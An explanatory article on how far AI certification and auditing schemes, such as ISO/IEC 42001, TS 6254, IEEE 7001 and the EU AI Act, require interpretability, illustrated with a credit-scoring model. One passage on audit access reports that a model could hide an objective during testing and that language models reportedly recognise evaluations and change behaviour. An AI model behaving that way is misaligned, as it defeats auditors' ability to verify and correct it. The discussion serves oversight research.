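# Interpretability in AI certification and auditing: required, optional or absent

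## What do certification, auditing and interpretability mean for an AI system?

Certification of an AI system is a written statement by an independent body that the system, or the organisation behind it, meets stated requirements. It is normally based on an audit, a systematic, independent examination of evidence against stated criteria. Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model's structure and computations produce its outputs. Most AI certification schemes and audits rely on documents, processes and test results, and few examine how the model works internally. Standards bodies, lawmakers and researchers use these terms differently, and some disputes about whether certification should cover interpretability are about what the terms mean.

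Suppose a consumer lender uses a machine-learning model to decide on loan applications. The model takes in a few hundred facts about each applicant, such as income, debts, missed payments and years in the present job, and returns a probability of default. The lender refuses anyone above 8%. Banks that buy the lender's loans want assurance that the model is accurate and treats applicants fairly, so the lender would like a certificate to show them. The lender has to settle who would issue the certificate, what it would cover and which requirements would apply.

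### Who does what

The lender is asking for a conformity assessment, which is any procedure that shows whether a product, process, organisation or person meets stated requirements. *Conformity assessment — Vocabulary and general principles* (2020), published jointly by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines it as "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". A sound assessment may also show that the lender's model fails to meet the requirements.

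A committee of experts writes the standard, the document that contains the requirements. A scheme owner then builds a scheme that a certification body can carry out. ISO/IEC's draft guide *Conformity assessment — Fundamentals of and guidelines for conformity assessment schemes* (2025) defines a scheme as a set of rules and procedures that describes the object under assessment, identifies the requirements and provides the methodology. The owner can be a public authority, a trade association or a certification body, and need not operate the scheme itself. The certification body deals with the lender. It chooses what to examine, gathers evidence, reviews it, decides whether to certify, and issues the statement. It then repeats some of the checks at intervals (surveillance) so that the certificate stays valid. Auditors who work for the certification body examine the evidence. An accreditation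 body attests that the certification body is competent, impartial and consistent in its work, but does not assess the lender's model.

Only a third party can certify the model. A third party is an organisation that is independent of the lender and has no interest in the model as a user. If the lender itself states that its model conforms, ISO/IEC call that statement a declaration. A bank that buys the loans and sends its own inspectors is a second party. An audit by an outside consultant is still a first-party audit, not an independent one, if the consultant acts on the lender's behalf and under its control. An audit can also end in a report without leading to a certificate.

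Under this division of labour, the people who write the standard and the scheme decide whether interpretability is assessed. An auditor can record a failure only against a written requirement. If neither the standard nor the scheme contains a requirement about the model's inner workings, the auditor has no criterion for assessing them, and the certificate gives no information about them.

### Four things a certificate can cover

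The object of a conformity assessment can be almost anything that requirements apply to, including a data set or a claim. Four objects matter most for an AI system, and the lender could get a certificate for any of them.

| Object | What the certificate would attest | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Management system | The lender assigns responsibility for its AI, assesses risks, keeps records and corrects faults | Whether any one model is accurate, fair or understandable |
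| Development process | The team followed a set procedure for choosing data, training, testing and release | Whether the model that came out of the procedure performs well |
| Product | One version of the credit model, in a stated use, stayed within limits on error and on gaps in approval rates | Later versions, and the lender's conduct around the model |
| Person | A named employee has shown the knowledge and skill to validate credit models | The lender's models and the lender's conduct |

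Changing an AI system affects each kind of certificate differently. Suppose the lender replaces a simple points table with a large neural network. A management-system certificate, such as one against the AI standard ISO/IEC 42001, could remain valid as it stands, provided the lender followed its own procedure for changes. A product certificate for the points table would not cover the network. The employee's personal certificate would remain valid even if she left for a competitor. A customer who sees "certified" on the lender's website cannot easily tell which of these the lender holds.

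A scheme can cover more than one object. ISO/IEC give the example of a product together with its production process. A combined scheme for the credit model would close some of the gaps in the table, but it would cover interpretability only if one of its requirements addressed it.

### Transparency, explainability and interpretability

ISO and IEC define transparency as the property that "appropriate information about the system is communicated to relevant stakeholders". This information can include the system's purpose, performance, limitations, data sources and design choices, but it need not include how the model computes its outputs.

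ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability* (2025) defines explainability as the property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". It uses explainability as the umbrella term and acknowledges that terminology in the field is inconsistent. Under this definition, explainability depends on the audience, since an explanation of why an application was refused may satisfy a statistician but mean nothing to the applicant.

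Interpretability concerns the model itself. The March 2025 draft of the same ISO/IEC specification has no separate entry for the word, but it defines "intrinsic interpretability" as the property of a model that holds its criteria and decision process "in an intelligible way in its structure or content". According to the draft, a structure of millions of parameters does not usually count as intelligible, even if its contents can be seen.

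A points table shows what does count. Say that every applicant starts with 300 points, gains 4 for each year in the present job, loses 60 for each recent missed payment and loses 2 for each percentage point of income that goes on debt. The lender approves at 250 or above. An applicant with five years in the job, one missed payment and 30% of income going on debt scores

$$300 + (4 \times 5) - (60 \times 1) - (2 \times 30) = 200,$$

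and the lender refuses. Without the missed payment the score would have been 260 and the lender would have approved. A loan officer can do this in her head, an ability for which the draft has the name simulatability. With a network of two million parameters nobody can.

The three properties come apart in practice:

- The lender runs the network and publishes its purpose, its training data, its error rates and the cases where it performs badly. The system is transparent. No applicant can find out the reason for a refusal, and nobody understands the computation.
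- The lender keeps the network and adds a tool that changes one input at a time and records the effect. For one applicant the tool finds that removing a missed payment would lower the predicted default risk from 9.1% to 6.8%, so the refusal letter names the missed payment. The system now has some explainability, and the network is as hard to read as before.
- The lender goes back to the points table and keeps it secret. The model is fully interpretable to the few employees who can see it. For applicants and regulators the system is neither transparent nor explainable.

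ISO's definition of explainability also allows explanations to give reasons that may not have affected the decision. The ISO/IEC draft accepts either a rationale, which identifies causes that affected the decision, or a justification, which is information sufficient to choose that decision, with no assumption about what actually affected it. Suppose that the lender's policy allows refusal whenever debt takes up 45% of income. A letter citing the applicant's debts could then justify a refusal even if the network's score hardly depended on them. Under the draft's wording, that letter expresses a valid explanation. A scheme that required only "explainability" could therefore accept explanations that have little to do with the model's computation. The draft does define a check called behavioural accuracy, which is the match between the outcomes an explanation leads to and the system's actual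 decisions. But this check compares only outcomes, so an explanation could pass it while citing factors that didn't affect the decision.

### What auditors can see, and what they can do with it

Researchers classify audits by the type of access the auditor has. With black-box access, the lender's auditor can only submit made-up applications and see the decisions. With grey-box access, she also sees some internal information, such as the exact probability behind each refusal or selected activations (the intermediate numbers a network computes as it processes an input). With white-box access, she can inspect the model's weights and activations and run her own analyses on them. Outside-the-box access covers everything around the model: documents, training data, code, logs and the staff who built it.

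Seth and Sankarapu (2026) take these categories from earlier work and rank them on one scale in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, a position paper from the company laboratory Lexsi Labs. The scale runs from behavioural (their word for black-box) through outside-the-box and grey-box to white-box, with a further "state-embedded" level at the top. The ranking is convenient for comparing laws but a little misleading for the lender, because documents and weights are separate things to ask for. An auditor might receive every weight in the network and no record of the training data, or the reverse, and it is hard to rank either above the other.

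An auditor's access to a system limits which methods they can use. An inherently interpretable model, such as the points table, is readable as built, so the auditor only needs to see it. A post-hoc explanation is an account of an output that a separate method produces afterwards, such as a score for each input's influence. Many of these methods need only black-box access, as the lender's one-input-at-a-time tool does. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect a concept or state. The lender's auditor could use one to check whether the activations reveal an applicant's ethnicity, which the lender never entered. Success would show only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. A circuit is a part of a neural network that researchers identify as carrying out a particular behaviour, such as the units that together raise the risk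 score when someone has changed jobs often. Probes need at least access to activations, and work on circuits generally needs white-box access. Both belong to mechanistic interpretability, the research that explains a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations.

Not every claim needs this much evidence. An auditor with a suitable sample of applications can test a claim about outputs from outside, such as "Approval rates for men and women differ by less than two percentage points". "No part of the network works as a stand-in for ethnicity" is an absence claim, a claim that a model lacks a property, and is much harder to settle by looking at decisions. Seth and Sankarapu consider behavioural evidence sufficient for bounds on bias but not for the absence of a hidden objective, because a model that conceals an objective during testing produces the same test results as a model that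 never had one. A credit model that turns a few hundred numbers into one probability is unlikely to conceal an objective. The concern applies to large language models, where researchers have reported evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can change how it behaves. Some researchers conclude that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit of such systems.

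### Auditable but opaque, readable but unauditable

Auditability is how well a system and its records allow an independent party to check claims about the system. It depends on evidence and access, and an auditor can have plenty of both even if nobody understands the model.

Suppose the lender keeps a dated copy of every version of its network, the data behind each one, the results of each validation test, and a log of the inputs, version number and score for every application. When a refused applicant complains, the auditor finds the log entry, reruns the right version on the logged inputs, obtains the same 9.1%, and confirms that this is above the 8% limit. She can also check the lender's accuracy figures against later repayments, but she cannot explain how the network arrived at 9.1%.

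A competitor uses a points table in a spreadsheet. Employees have changed the points several times, overwritten the old file and kept no log of decisions. Anyone can understand any version of the table in a minute, but the auditor cannot establish which version was used to refuse which applicant, or whether the competitor applied the table at all. She would have the same problem if the competitor had perfect records but would not let her see them.

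The phrase "black box" covers both situations, so the ISO/IEC draft splits it into two terms. A system is a closed box if outsiders can obtain only its outputs, and an opaque box if the model has no intrinsic interpretability. The competitor's spreadsheet behind a locked door is only closed, while a neural network whose weights anyone can download is only opaque.

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by the High-Level Expert Group on AI that the Commission set up, state that it is not always possible to explain why a model has generated a particular output. Such cases "are referred to as 'black box' algorithms and require special attention", and the guidelines point to "other explicability measures" for them, such as traceability and auditability. Traceability here means records from which someone can reconstruct how a decision came about.

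So the group offered auditability as a fallback where explanation fails. That is reasonable, and the lender's well-kept logs are useful, but they are a poor replacement for an explanation. In the same passage the group warned that people cannot properly contest a decision without information of this kind, and the applicant whose 9.1% the auditor has just confirmed still does not know what to contest. The passage also does not address whether the developer had a choice. Our lender could have used a points table, perhaps with some loss of accuracy, so its lack of an explanation follows partly from a business decision. Elsewhere the guidelines separate the two ideas. The European Commission's summary of the seven requirements for trustworthy AI puts explanation under transparency and auditability under accountability.

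### What "optional" can mean

People use "optional" for several arrangements between requiring interpretability and leaving it out. ISO/IEC standards mark some of the differences with verbs: "shall" for a requirement, "should" for a recommendation, "may" for a permission and "can" for a possibility. Normative text sets requirements, and informative text only helps the reader.

- Informative text. An annex describes methods for interpreting credit models and their weaknesses. The lender may never open it, and the auditor cannot record a failure against it.
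- A recommendation. The standard reads: "The developer should analyse which internal features drive the score." An auditor may ask about the analysis and comment on its absence, but a lender that declines to do it still conforms.
- A conditional requirement. "Where the model decides on credit for individuals, the developer shall analyse..." The lender has no choice once the condition holds, and the argument moves to the condition. A phrase like "where technically feasible" would hand much of the decision back to the lender.
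- A control that the organisation may exclude with reasons. The standard lists interpretability analysis among its controls (specific measures against a risk), and the lender either carries it out or records why it does not apply. ISO/IEC 42001 uses a list of controls in this way. A good deal then depends on whether the auditor accepts "our network is too complex to interpret" as a reason.
- A separate module. The lender obtains the basic certificate and can apply for another one on interpretability. Applying is voluntary, and every requirement inside the module is a "shall".

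These arrangements differ mainly in what the banks that buy the loans can learn from the certificate. Under informative text or a recommendation, a lender would hold the same certificate whether it studied its network closely or never looked at it. With an excludable control, the banks can see whether the lender excluded it if they can obtain the lender's list of exclusions. With a module, anyone can see whether the lender has the extra certificate.

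The standard as a whole can also be voluntary and still carry legal weight. In the European Union, a harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law it covers. A company may instead prove compliance another way, usually with more work and less certainty. If such a standard contained a "shall" on interpretability, the lender could legally refuse to follow it but would probably comply.

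## How do ISO, IEC and IEEE standards treat interpretability?

ISO/IEC 42001, the standard certification bodies use to audit how a company manages AI, does not require the company to find out how a model works internally. ISO and IEC have published a separate document on explainability and interpretability, but it is guidance, so an auditor cannot fail a company for ignoring it. Another of their standards defines terms for describing AI systems. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that also writes standards, instead defined levels of transparency.

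### The specification on explainability

ISO/IEC published TS 6254, their document on explainability and interpretability, in September 2025. It is a Technical Specification (TS), a type of document that ISO uses when experts are not yet ready to agree on a full International Standard. TS 6254 describes methods for reaching explainability objectives and gives guidance on where in an AI system's life cycle each method applies.

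The specification's introduction attributes the inconsistent terminology to the number of communities in the field, which discuss the same methods under the names "explainability", "interpretability" and sometimes "transparency". ISO/IEC want to help readers comply with regulatory requirements, whichever of these words a regulator has used, but set no requirement of their own in the specification. They offer a taxonomy and a list of methods, and call both non-exhaustive.

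One clause covers the people who might want an explanation, including developers, users and regulators. It has separate entries for evaluators, who test how well a system performs, and auditors, who check it against requirements. The auditors' entry can only be a few lines long, because eight other headings begin on the same page, while the description of methods takes up about 25 pages. A later clause on verification distinguishes evaluating the explanation tool from using explanations to evaluate the system. The lender's auditor would need to evaluate the tool first, since a faulty one could hide bias in the credit model or show bias that isn't there.

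TS 6254 sorts the technical approaches into four families:

- Empirical analysis studies how the system behaves on chosen data. The lender could break down its errors by type of applicant, or remove one input altogether, retrain the network and measure the change (an ablation).
- Post-hoc interpretation works on a finished model. A local method explains one decision, as the lender's one-input-at-a-time tool does, and a global method describes how the model typically operates.
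- Inherently interpretable components include models such as the points table.
- Architecture- and task-driven explainability means designing the system so that it yields explanatory material as it runs. The lender could have one network score income, debts and repayment history separately and then combine the three scores by a simple rule.

A company could pick a method from the first family and never examine the model's internals. The contents list has no separate heading for mechanistic interpretability, though work on circuits might fit under global post-hoc methods.

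An informative annex in the March 2025 ISO/IEC draft covers concerns and limitations. It lists confirmation bias, over-interpretation and misinterpretation among the problems readers may have. For example, an auditor who already suspects the credit model of discrimination may see postcode near the top of a list of influential inputs and stop looking. Other headings cover overly persuasive explanations, leaks of private or security-sensitive information, and information overload. No heading covers a mismatch between an explanation and the model's actual computation, although a certifier would probably worry about that first.

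Suppose three lenders say they follow TS 6254. The first applies a global post-hoc method to every model, the second only analyses errors, and the third reads the document and decides that its models need no explanation. An auditor could find the third lender's decision unwise, but the lender has not violated anything in the specification. A scheme owner could change this by adding its own requirement, such as "The lender shall apply a global post-hoc method to each credit model and report how often the explanation leads to the model's actual decision." The auditor could then check lenders against that requirement, using the terms as TS 6254 defines them. ISO and IEC have not written such a requirement into ISO/IEC 42001, whose only normative reference (a document whose content counts as part of the requirements) is a standard on AI concepts and terminology.

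### A vocabulary for disclosure

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), numbered 12792, classifies the information that an organisation might disclose about an AI system. The classification has four levels:

- Context: the system's relation to society, workers, consumers and the environment.
- System: purposes, capabilities, limitations, recommended and precluded uses, inputs and outputs, logging, and quality and performance.
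- Model: the type of technology, the features it extracts from the input, the algorithm, the procedure for building the model, the settings and the data.
- Data set: origin, properties, biases and preparation.

ISO and IEC describe the model level as dealing with the system's internal functioning, so in one sense the taxonomy does cover the model's internals. The lender could fill in this level by stating that it uses a neural network with two million parameters and 300 inputs, describing the training procedure, and giving the number of past loans in the training data. An engineer could build a similar network from that description, but could not tell why the lender's network refused a particular applicant or whether some part of it works as a stand-in for ethnicity. The entries cover how the developer designed and built the model, but not what the network learned from the data, which the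 developer may not know.

The system level also has an entry on access to internal elements. ISO and IEC connect this with releasing source code, but say release is not appropriate if the code is proprietary. More generally, an organisation can weigh the benefits and drawbacks of each disclosure, and not every element applies to every system. A bank that receives a description with little detail from the lender therefore cannot say that the omissions breach the standard.

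Because the taxonomy is modular, a company that builds on another developer's general-purpose model can refer to that developer's documentation for the model level and write only the system level itself. If the lender does this, its account of the model's internals is limited to what the developer chose to publish.

A shared vocabulary still helps an auditor, who can compare what two lenders have written under "functional limitations" and see when one has left the entry blank. ISO and IEC intend the taxonomy as a basis for more specific standards, so a standard on credit models could make some of the taxonomy's entries mandatory.

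### An audit against ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI. CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, approved it unchanged as a European standard in March 2026, but that approval alone does not make it a harmonised standard under EU law. The Bureau of Indian Standards published the same text under the same title in 2024.

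The lender completes most of the work before an auditor arrives. It decides which activities the management system covers, writes an AI policy and sets criteria for which risks are acceptable. In the risk assessment that follows, it has to assess each risk's consequences for itself, for individuals and for societies, estimate the likelihood where that applies, determine the level of risk and compare the result with its criteria. A separate impact assessment examines how the system could affect people and feeds into the risk assessment. The lender might, for example, identify the risk that nobody can explain the network's refusals and rate it as moderate.

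The next step is risk treatment. The lender determines which controls it needs and compares them with the 38 reference controls in Annex A to check that it has not missed a necessary one. The reference controls include documenting the data, defining how to validate the system, keeping event logs and allocating responsibilities among suppliers. None of the 38 mentions explainability or interpretability. Annex A is normative, but the lender does not have to use every control in it and can add its own.

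The lender records its choices in a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. It can justify an exclusion by showing that the risk assessment does not call for the control and that no outside rule requires it. Part of the lender's statement might look like this:

| Control | Decision | Lender's reason |
|---|---|---|
| A.6.2.4 Verification and validation | Included | Wrong scores harm applicants and cause losses |
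| A.6.2.8 Event logs | Included | Staff must be able to reconstruct a refusal |
| A.10.3 Suppliers | Excluded | The lender builds its models in-house from its own records |
| Lender's own control: a loan officer reviews every predicted risk between 8% and 9% | Included | Nobody can explain the network's refusals |

The treatment in the last row deals with the unexplained refusals without making the network easier to understand. The standard allows this because it leaves the choice of treatment to the lender. Management must approve the treatment plan and accept the remaining risk.

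An outside certification body then audits the lender in two stages, following ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. In stage 1, the auditor reads the policy, the risk assessment and the statement of applicability to judge whether the lender is ready. In stage 2, she checks whether the lender does what these documents describe. She might choose three changes to the credit model from the past year and ask for the risk assessment, validation record and approval for each. If the lender's validation plan limits the gap in approval rates to two percentage points and staff released a version with a gap of five, that is a nonconformity. She has no reason to examine the network's internal workings unless the lender's own procedures provide for it.

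When the auditor finds a nonconformity, the lender has to correct it, look for its cause, check for similar faults elsewhere and review whether the correction worked. After certification, the auditor returns at least once a year for a smaller surveillance audit, and the lender goes through recertification every three years.

### Where explainability appears in ISO/IEC 42001

The standard refers to explainability mostly in its annexes. According to the introduction, automatic decisions that people cannot explain may need special management. Annex C, which is informative, lists "transparency and explainability" among possible objectives and the lack of them among possible sources of risk. Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023) has the same two entries. Annex C describes explainability as explaining the important factors behind a result to interested parties in a way that people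 can understand. That is narrower than the definition in TS 6254.

Annex B contains more. It gives implementation guidance for each of the 38 controls, and explainability comes up in several places:

- When an organisation assesses impacts on individuals, transparency and explainability are among the areas it can consider.
- Data management can include the ability to explain how the system uses data to reach an output, "if the system requires transparency and explainability".
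- Explainability is one of the example objectives for responsible use.
- Evaluation criteria can include methods for checking whether people who act on the outputs, or who are subject to the resulting decisions, can interpret them adequately.

The last item is a useful test, and the lender could run it by giving loan officers 50 past scores and asking what each implies. But it only tests whether people understand the outputs. A loan officer can know exactly what a 9.1% risk of default means without knowing how the network computed it.

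ISO and IEC label Annex B normative, but its sentences use "should" and "can", and its opening clause lets organisations leave out guidance without recording or justifying the omission. The main text does require organisations to consider the guidance when they implement controls. An auditor could therefore fault a lender that had never looked at Annex B, but not one that had read the passages on explainability and decided not to follow them.

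ISO/IEC 42001 allows a certified lender to run a neural network that nobody understands, apply none of the methods in TS 6254 and give applicants no reasons for refusals, although consumer-credit law may well require reasons. The lender does not have to explain the absence of interpretability analysis in its statement of applicability, because such analysis is not one of the standard's reference controls.

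An audit can still cover explainability because of the lender's own decisions. If the lender adopts explainability as an objective, it has to monitor progress, and an auditor can record a failure if it does not. An auditor can also record a failure if the lender's risk assessment rates unexplained refusals as unacceptable and the lender leaves that risk untreated. A contract or a law can also make explainability part of the audit, because the lender must determine what its customers and regulators require and commit to meeting applicable requirements. In each case, the criterion comes from the lender or from outside, and the standard only requires the lender to follow it through.

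This flexibility is sensible because ISO/IEC 42001 applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI. Requiring a bakery that buys software to forecast bread sales to analyse the model's internals would be absurd. But this is a better argument against a universal requirement than against a reference control. If interpretability were added to the standard's 38 reference controls, the bakery could exclude it with one line in its statement of applicability, whereas a lender would have to give a reason that its auditor could question.

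The banks that buy the loans could see from the statement of applicability whether the lender had added its own interpretability control. But the standard requires the lender to make its necessary controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate", so the lender has some room to refuse.

### What the certification bodies must do

ISO/IEC 42006 (*Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification*, 2025) adds rules for the bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. Accreditation bodies can use it to judge these certifiers.

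Much of it concerns the auditors' competence. Each auditor needs education or training equivalent to university level, at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI systems. Auditors must also have completed at least 24 hours of training that included audits of AI management systems. Their auditing experience must come from the last five years and total at least ten audit days or three management-system audits. A team leader needs more, although three information-security audits can replace three AI audits until the end of 2027.

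The audit team as a whole must know every control in Annex A, as well as risk assessment, data quality, bias, algorithms and machine-learning methods. It must also be able to trace signs of serious harm back to the responsible element of the management system. In the lender's case, that might mean finding that nobody had reviewed the validation results before release. The team would not have to find the part of the network that produced the harmful scores. The competence rules do not mention skill in analysing a model's internals, and the standards they cite as relevant knowledge do not include TS 6254. A data protection specialist with one year of work on AI projects could qualify as an auditor, and that background may be enough for an audit of policies and records.

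The rules on independence also limit what an auditor can do about an opaque model. A certification body may not advise its clients on managing AI, carry out their internal audits or recommend specific solutions. The lender's auditor can point out that the lender could improve how it explains refusals, but she cannot tell it which interpretability method to use.

ISO and IEC require the certification body to ask, before the audit, whether the client will withhold any information about its management system because it is confidential, such as source code or raw data. The body then decides whether it can audit the management system adequately without that information. If it can't, the audit cannot take place until the two sides have arranged access. The body can therefore insist on seeing only what it needs to judge the management system, and it can issue the certificate without the network's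 weights if it sees no need for them.

The certificate must identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on, so a bank can check that the lender has sent it the right one. It must also state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services, so the lender may not use it to mark the credit model as certified. A product scheme under a different standard, ISO/IEC 17065, could certify the model, and could accept the management-system certificate as part of the evidence to avoid repeating work. Such a scheme could add a requirement on interpretability.

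### Graded transparency in IEEE 7001

IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, treats transparency as measurable. It has separate scales for users, the general public and bystanders, certification agencies and auditors, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. The levels run from 0 (no transparency) to 5, and each describes a property that an assessor can find to be present or absent.

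The separate scales reflect different needs. A certifier mostly wants evidence about design and testing before a system goes into use, while an accident investigator wants recordings of what the system did in the minutes before the accident. A self-driving car with excellent test reports but no recorder would deserve a high grade on the certifier's scale and a low grade on the investigator's.

A buyer can specify levels before anyone builds the system, and an assessor can grade an existing one. The banks could ask the lender for a higher level on the certifiers' scale than on the public's, and an auditor could then fail the lender for falling short. TS 6254 gives an auditor no comparable basis for failing anyone. But the scales measure transparency, so a scheme owner who also wanted interpretability would have to write that requirement separately or check that the chosen level includes it.

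### The documents side by side

| Document | Status | What it contains on interpretability | Can an auditor fail a company on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025 | Technical Specification that gives guidance | Definitions, aims of different audiences, four families of methods, limitations | No, unless a scheme turns part of it into a requirement |
| ISO/IEC 12792:2025 | International and European standard that sets out a taxonomy | Entries for a model's design, algorithm and data, and for access to internal elements | Not for leaving out an entry, unless a scheme makes that entry mandatory |
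| ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | International and European standard with requirements for certification | No control on the subject; mentions of explainability in the introduction, the guidance and an informative annex | Only if the company's own objectives or risk assessment, a contract or a law brings it in |
| ISO/IEC 42006:2025 | International standard with requirements for certification bodies | No skill in analysing a model's internals among the competence rules | No, because its requirements apply to the certification body |
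| IEEE 7001 | Voluntary standard with graded levels | Levels of transparency for certifiers and four other groups | Yes, on transparency, once someone has specified a level |

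## What does the EU AI Act require for high-risk systems?

The EU AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to make the outputs interpretable to users, but it does not require anyone to understand how the model computes those outputs. Developers assess most kinds of high-risk system themselves. When an independent body takes part, it can examine the trained model only after other ways of checking have failed. The main duties start to apply in December 2027.

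### Which systems the rules cover, and from when

An AI system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product law that covers it. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, including biometric identification, recruitment and credit scoring. Annex I lists EU laws on products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. An AI system that is such a product, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the product law requires a third-party assessment. The lender's network scores individuals for credit, so it falls under Annex III. Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties, and the Commission has separate powers to evaluate those models.

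The law firm Osborne Clarke sets out the current definitions in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. The lender is both, because it built the network for its own use. If it licensed the network to a small bank, the bank would be a deployer and the lender would be the provider.

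Under the same definitions, an "AI system" infers from its input how to generate outputs. A points table that employees wrote by hand might not count, in which case the lender would avoid the Act's duties by using the most readable model available to it. It is harder to say whether a table counts if its points came from a statistical analysis of past loans.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. They apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I products, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) mention that late technical standards and late national arrangements for assessment had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

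Under the amended text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the Act covers a high-risk system already in use on the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The lender could put its network into service in November 2027 and keep it outside the high-risk rules as long as the design stayed much the same. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

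Five provisions bear on interpretability:

| Provision | Who owes what to whom | Does compliance require understanding the model's internals? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | The provider owes deployers outputs they can interpret, with instructions for use | No |
| Article 14 | The provider owes the deployer's overseers a system they can monitor, interpret and override | No |
| Annex IV | The provider owes authorities and notified bodies technical documentation | It requires knowledge of the design, but probably not of what the model learned |
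| Article 86 | The deployer owes affected people an explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements | Probably not, though readers disagree about how much the explanation must contain |
| Annex VII | The provider owes a notified body documents, data and, as a last resort, the trained model | No, but the body can ask to examine the model |

### Outputs that people can interpret

*Article 13*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". This requirement concerns the output, so a loan officer at the small bank who sees 9.1% should know that it is an estimated probability of default, not a ranking against other applicants, and that it is less reliable for people with short credit histories. The lender can explain this in a manual without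 knowing what any part of the network does.

Article 13 of the Act requires a high-risk system's instructions for use to cover its purpose, accuracy, known risks and oversight measures. Two other items relate more closely to explanation, and both are required only "where applicable": the system's technical capabilities to provide information relevant to explaining its output, and information that enables deployers to interpret that output.

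If the lender supplies its one-input-at-a-time tool with the network, the instructions must describe the tool. The natural reading of "where applicable" is that a lender that supplies no such tool has nothing to describe. The phrase could also mean "where this kind of system needs an explanation", but even then the entry only covers what goes into a manual. A duty to build an explanation feature would have to come from the general sentence about sufficient transparency.

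The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to enable the people who oversee a running system, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand its capacities and limitations, notice anomalies, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it (automation bias), and override or stop it. They must also be able to interpret the output correctly, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". "For example" makes the tools an illustration, and "available" suggests tools that already exist. A provider or an authority would have difficulty reading this as a requirement for a research programme on circuits.

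Overseers may still need more than a manual. Suppose a credit file contains a missed payment that belongs to somebody else, and the network returns 9.1%, slightly above the limit. If a tool showed how much the missed payment raised the score, the loan officer might check the entry and find the mistake. Without the tool, she has little reason to doubt the score, and although she can override the refusal, she would be guessing. One can fairly argue, then, that proportionate oversight of credit decisions includes reasons for individual scores. This argument supports a post-hoc tool but not a duty to study the network's internals.

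### What the documentation must contain

Before releasing a high-risk system, the provider must write technical documentation for national authorities and notified bodies. A notified body is an organisation, similar to a certification body, that a member state has approved to assess systems under the Act. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what the documentation must contain at minimum, "as applicable to the relevant AI system".

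The annex's design specifications include the general logic of the system and its algorithms, along with the main design choices, what the system optimises for and the relevance of its parameters. The lender could probably satisfy the "general logic" item by describing the network's design, without saying what the network learned, as with the model level of the ISO/IEC transparency taxonomy.

Annex IV does not make clear what it means by the "relevance" of parameters. An account of what each of two million weights contributes would be useless even if someone could produce it, so a sensible assessor would probably accept a ranking of the most influential inputs. Researchers have tried to write Annex IV statements from circuits, but the wording does not call for that method.

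Point 2(e) of the annex, as reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's site, has more practical effect. It requires an assessment of the technical measures needed to help deployers interpret outputs, so the lender has to consider which measures are needed and write down its answer. If it concludes that loan officers need no explanation tool, an authority can read and challenge its reasoning, which an ISO/IEC 42001 audit does not make possible.

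Under the Omnibus, according to the Future of Life Institute's text, small and medium-sized enterprises and somewhat larger "small mid-caps" may provide the Annex IV information in a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept.

### The refused applicant

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a person affected by certain decisions, which could well include a loan refusal, the right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the decision's main elements. The decision must be based on the output of a system listed in Annex III (except critical infrastructure systems), and it must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

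The deployer must provide this explanation. If the small bank licenses the lender's network, the applicant asks the bank, which may know only what the lender put in the instructions. Article 13 doesn't fully close this gap. It requires enough transparency for providers and deployers to meet their obligations in Chapter III, Section 3, but the duty to explain comes from Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. The bank would be wise to negotiate for explanation features in its licence rather than assume the Act entitles it to them.

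The Article 86 right to an explanation applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, and EU or national law can create exceptions. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, expects the right to have limited practical effect because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, contains an equivalent one. A refused applicant may therefore rely mostly on the GDPR to get an explanation.

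The Act applies in general from 2 August 2026, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, and the Omnibus postponed only three sections of the third chapter. Article 86 is therefore formally in force already. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk apply only from December 2027, and the exemption for older systems seems to cover every credit model now in use. An applicant who invoked Article 86 today would probably face both objections.

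### From usable instructions to faithful explanations

The Act's wording can support both looser and stricter interpretability requirements. The least demanding reading requires that deployers know what an output means and how to act on it. A stricter reading also requires reasons for each output. The strictest also requires those reasons to be faithful, meaning that they match what the model actually did.

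The wording of Articles 13 and 14 emphasises usable instructions. The articles concern interpreting a system's outputs, rely heavily on a manual and qualify the requirements for what it must say about explanation. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, goes further and links explainability techniques to several points of Article 13, including the general duty of transparency. This is good engineering advice, and it shows that the techniques can help a provider comply, but it does not show that a provider would be in breach without them.

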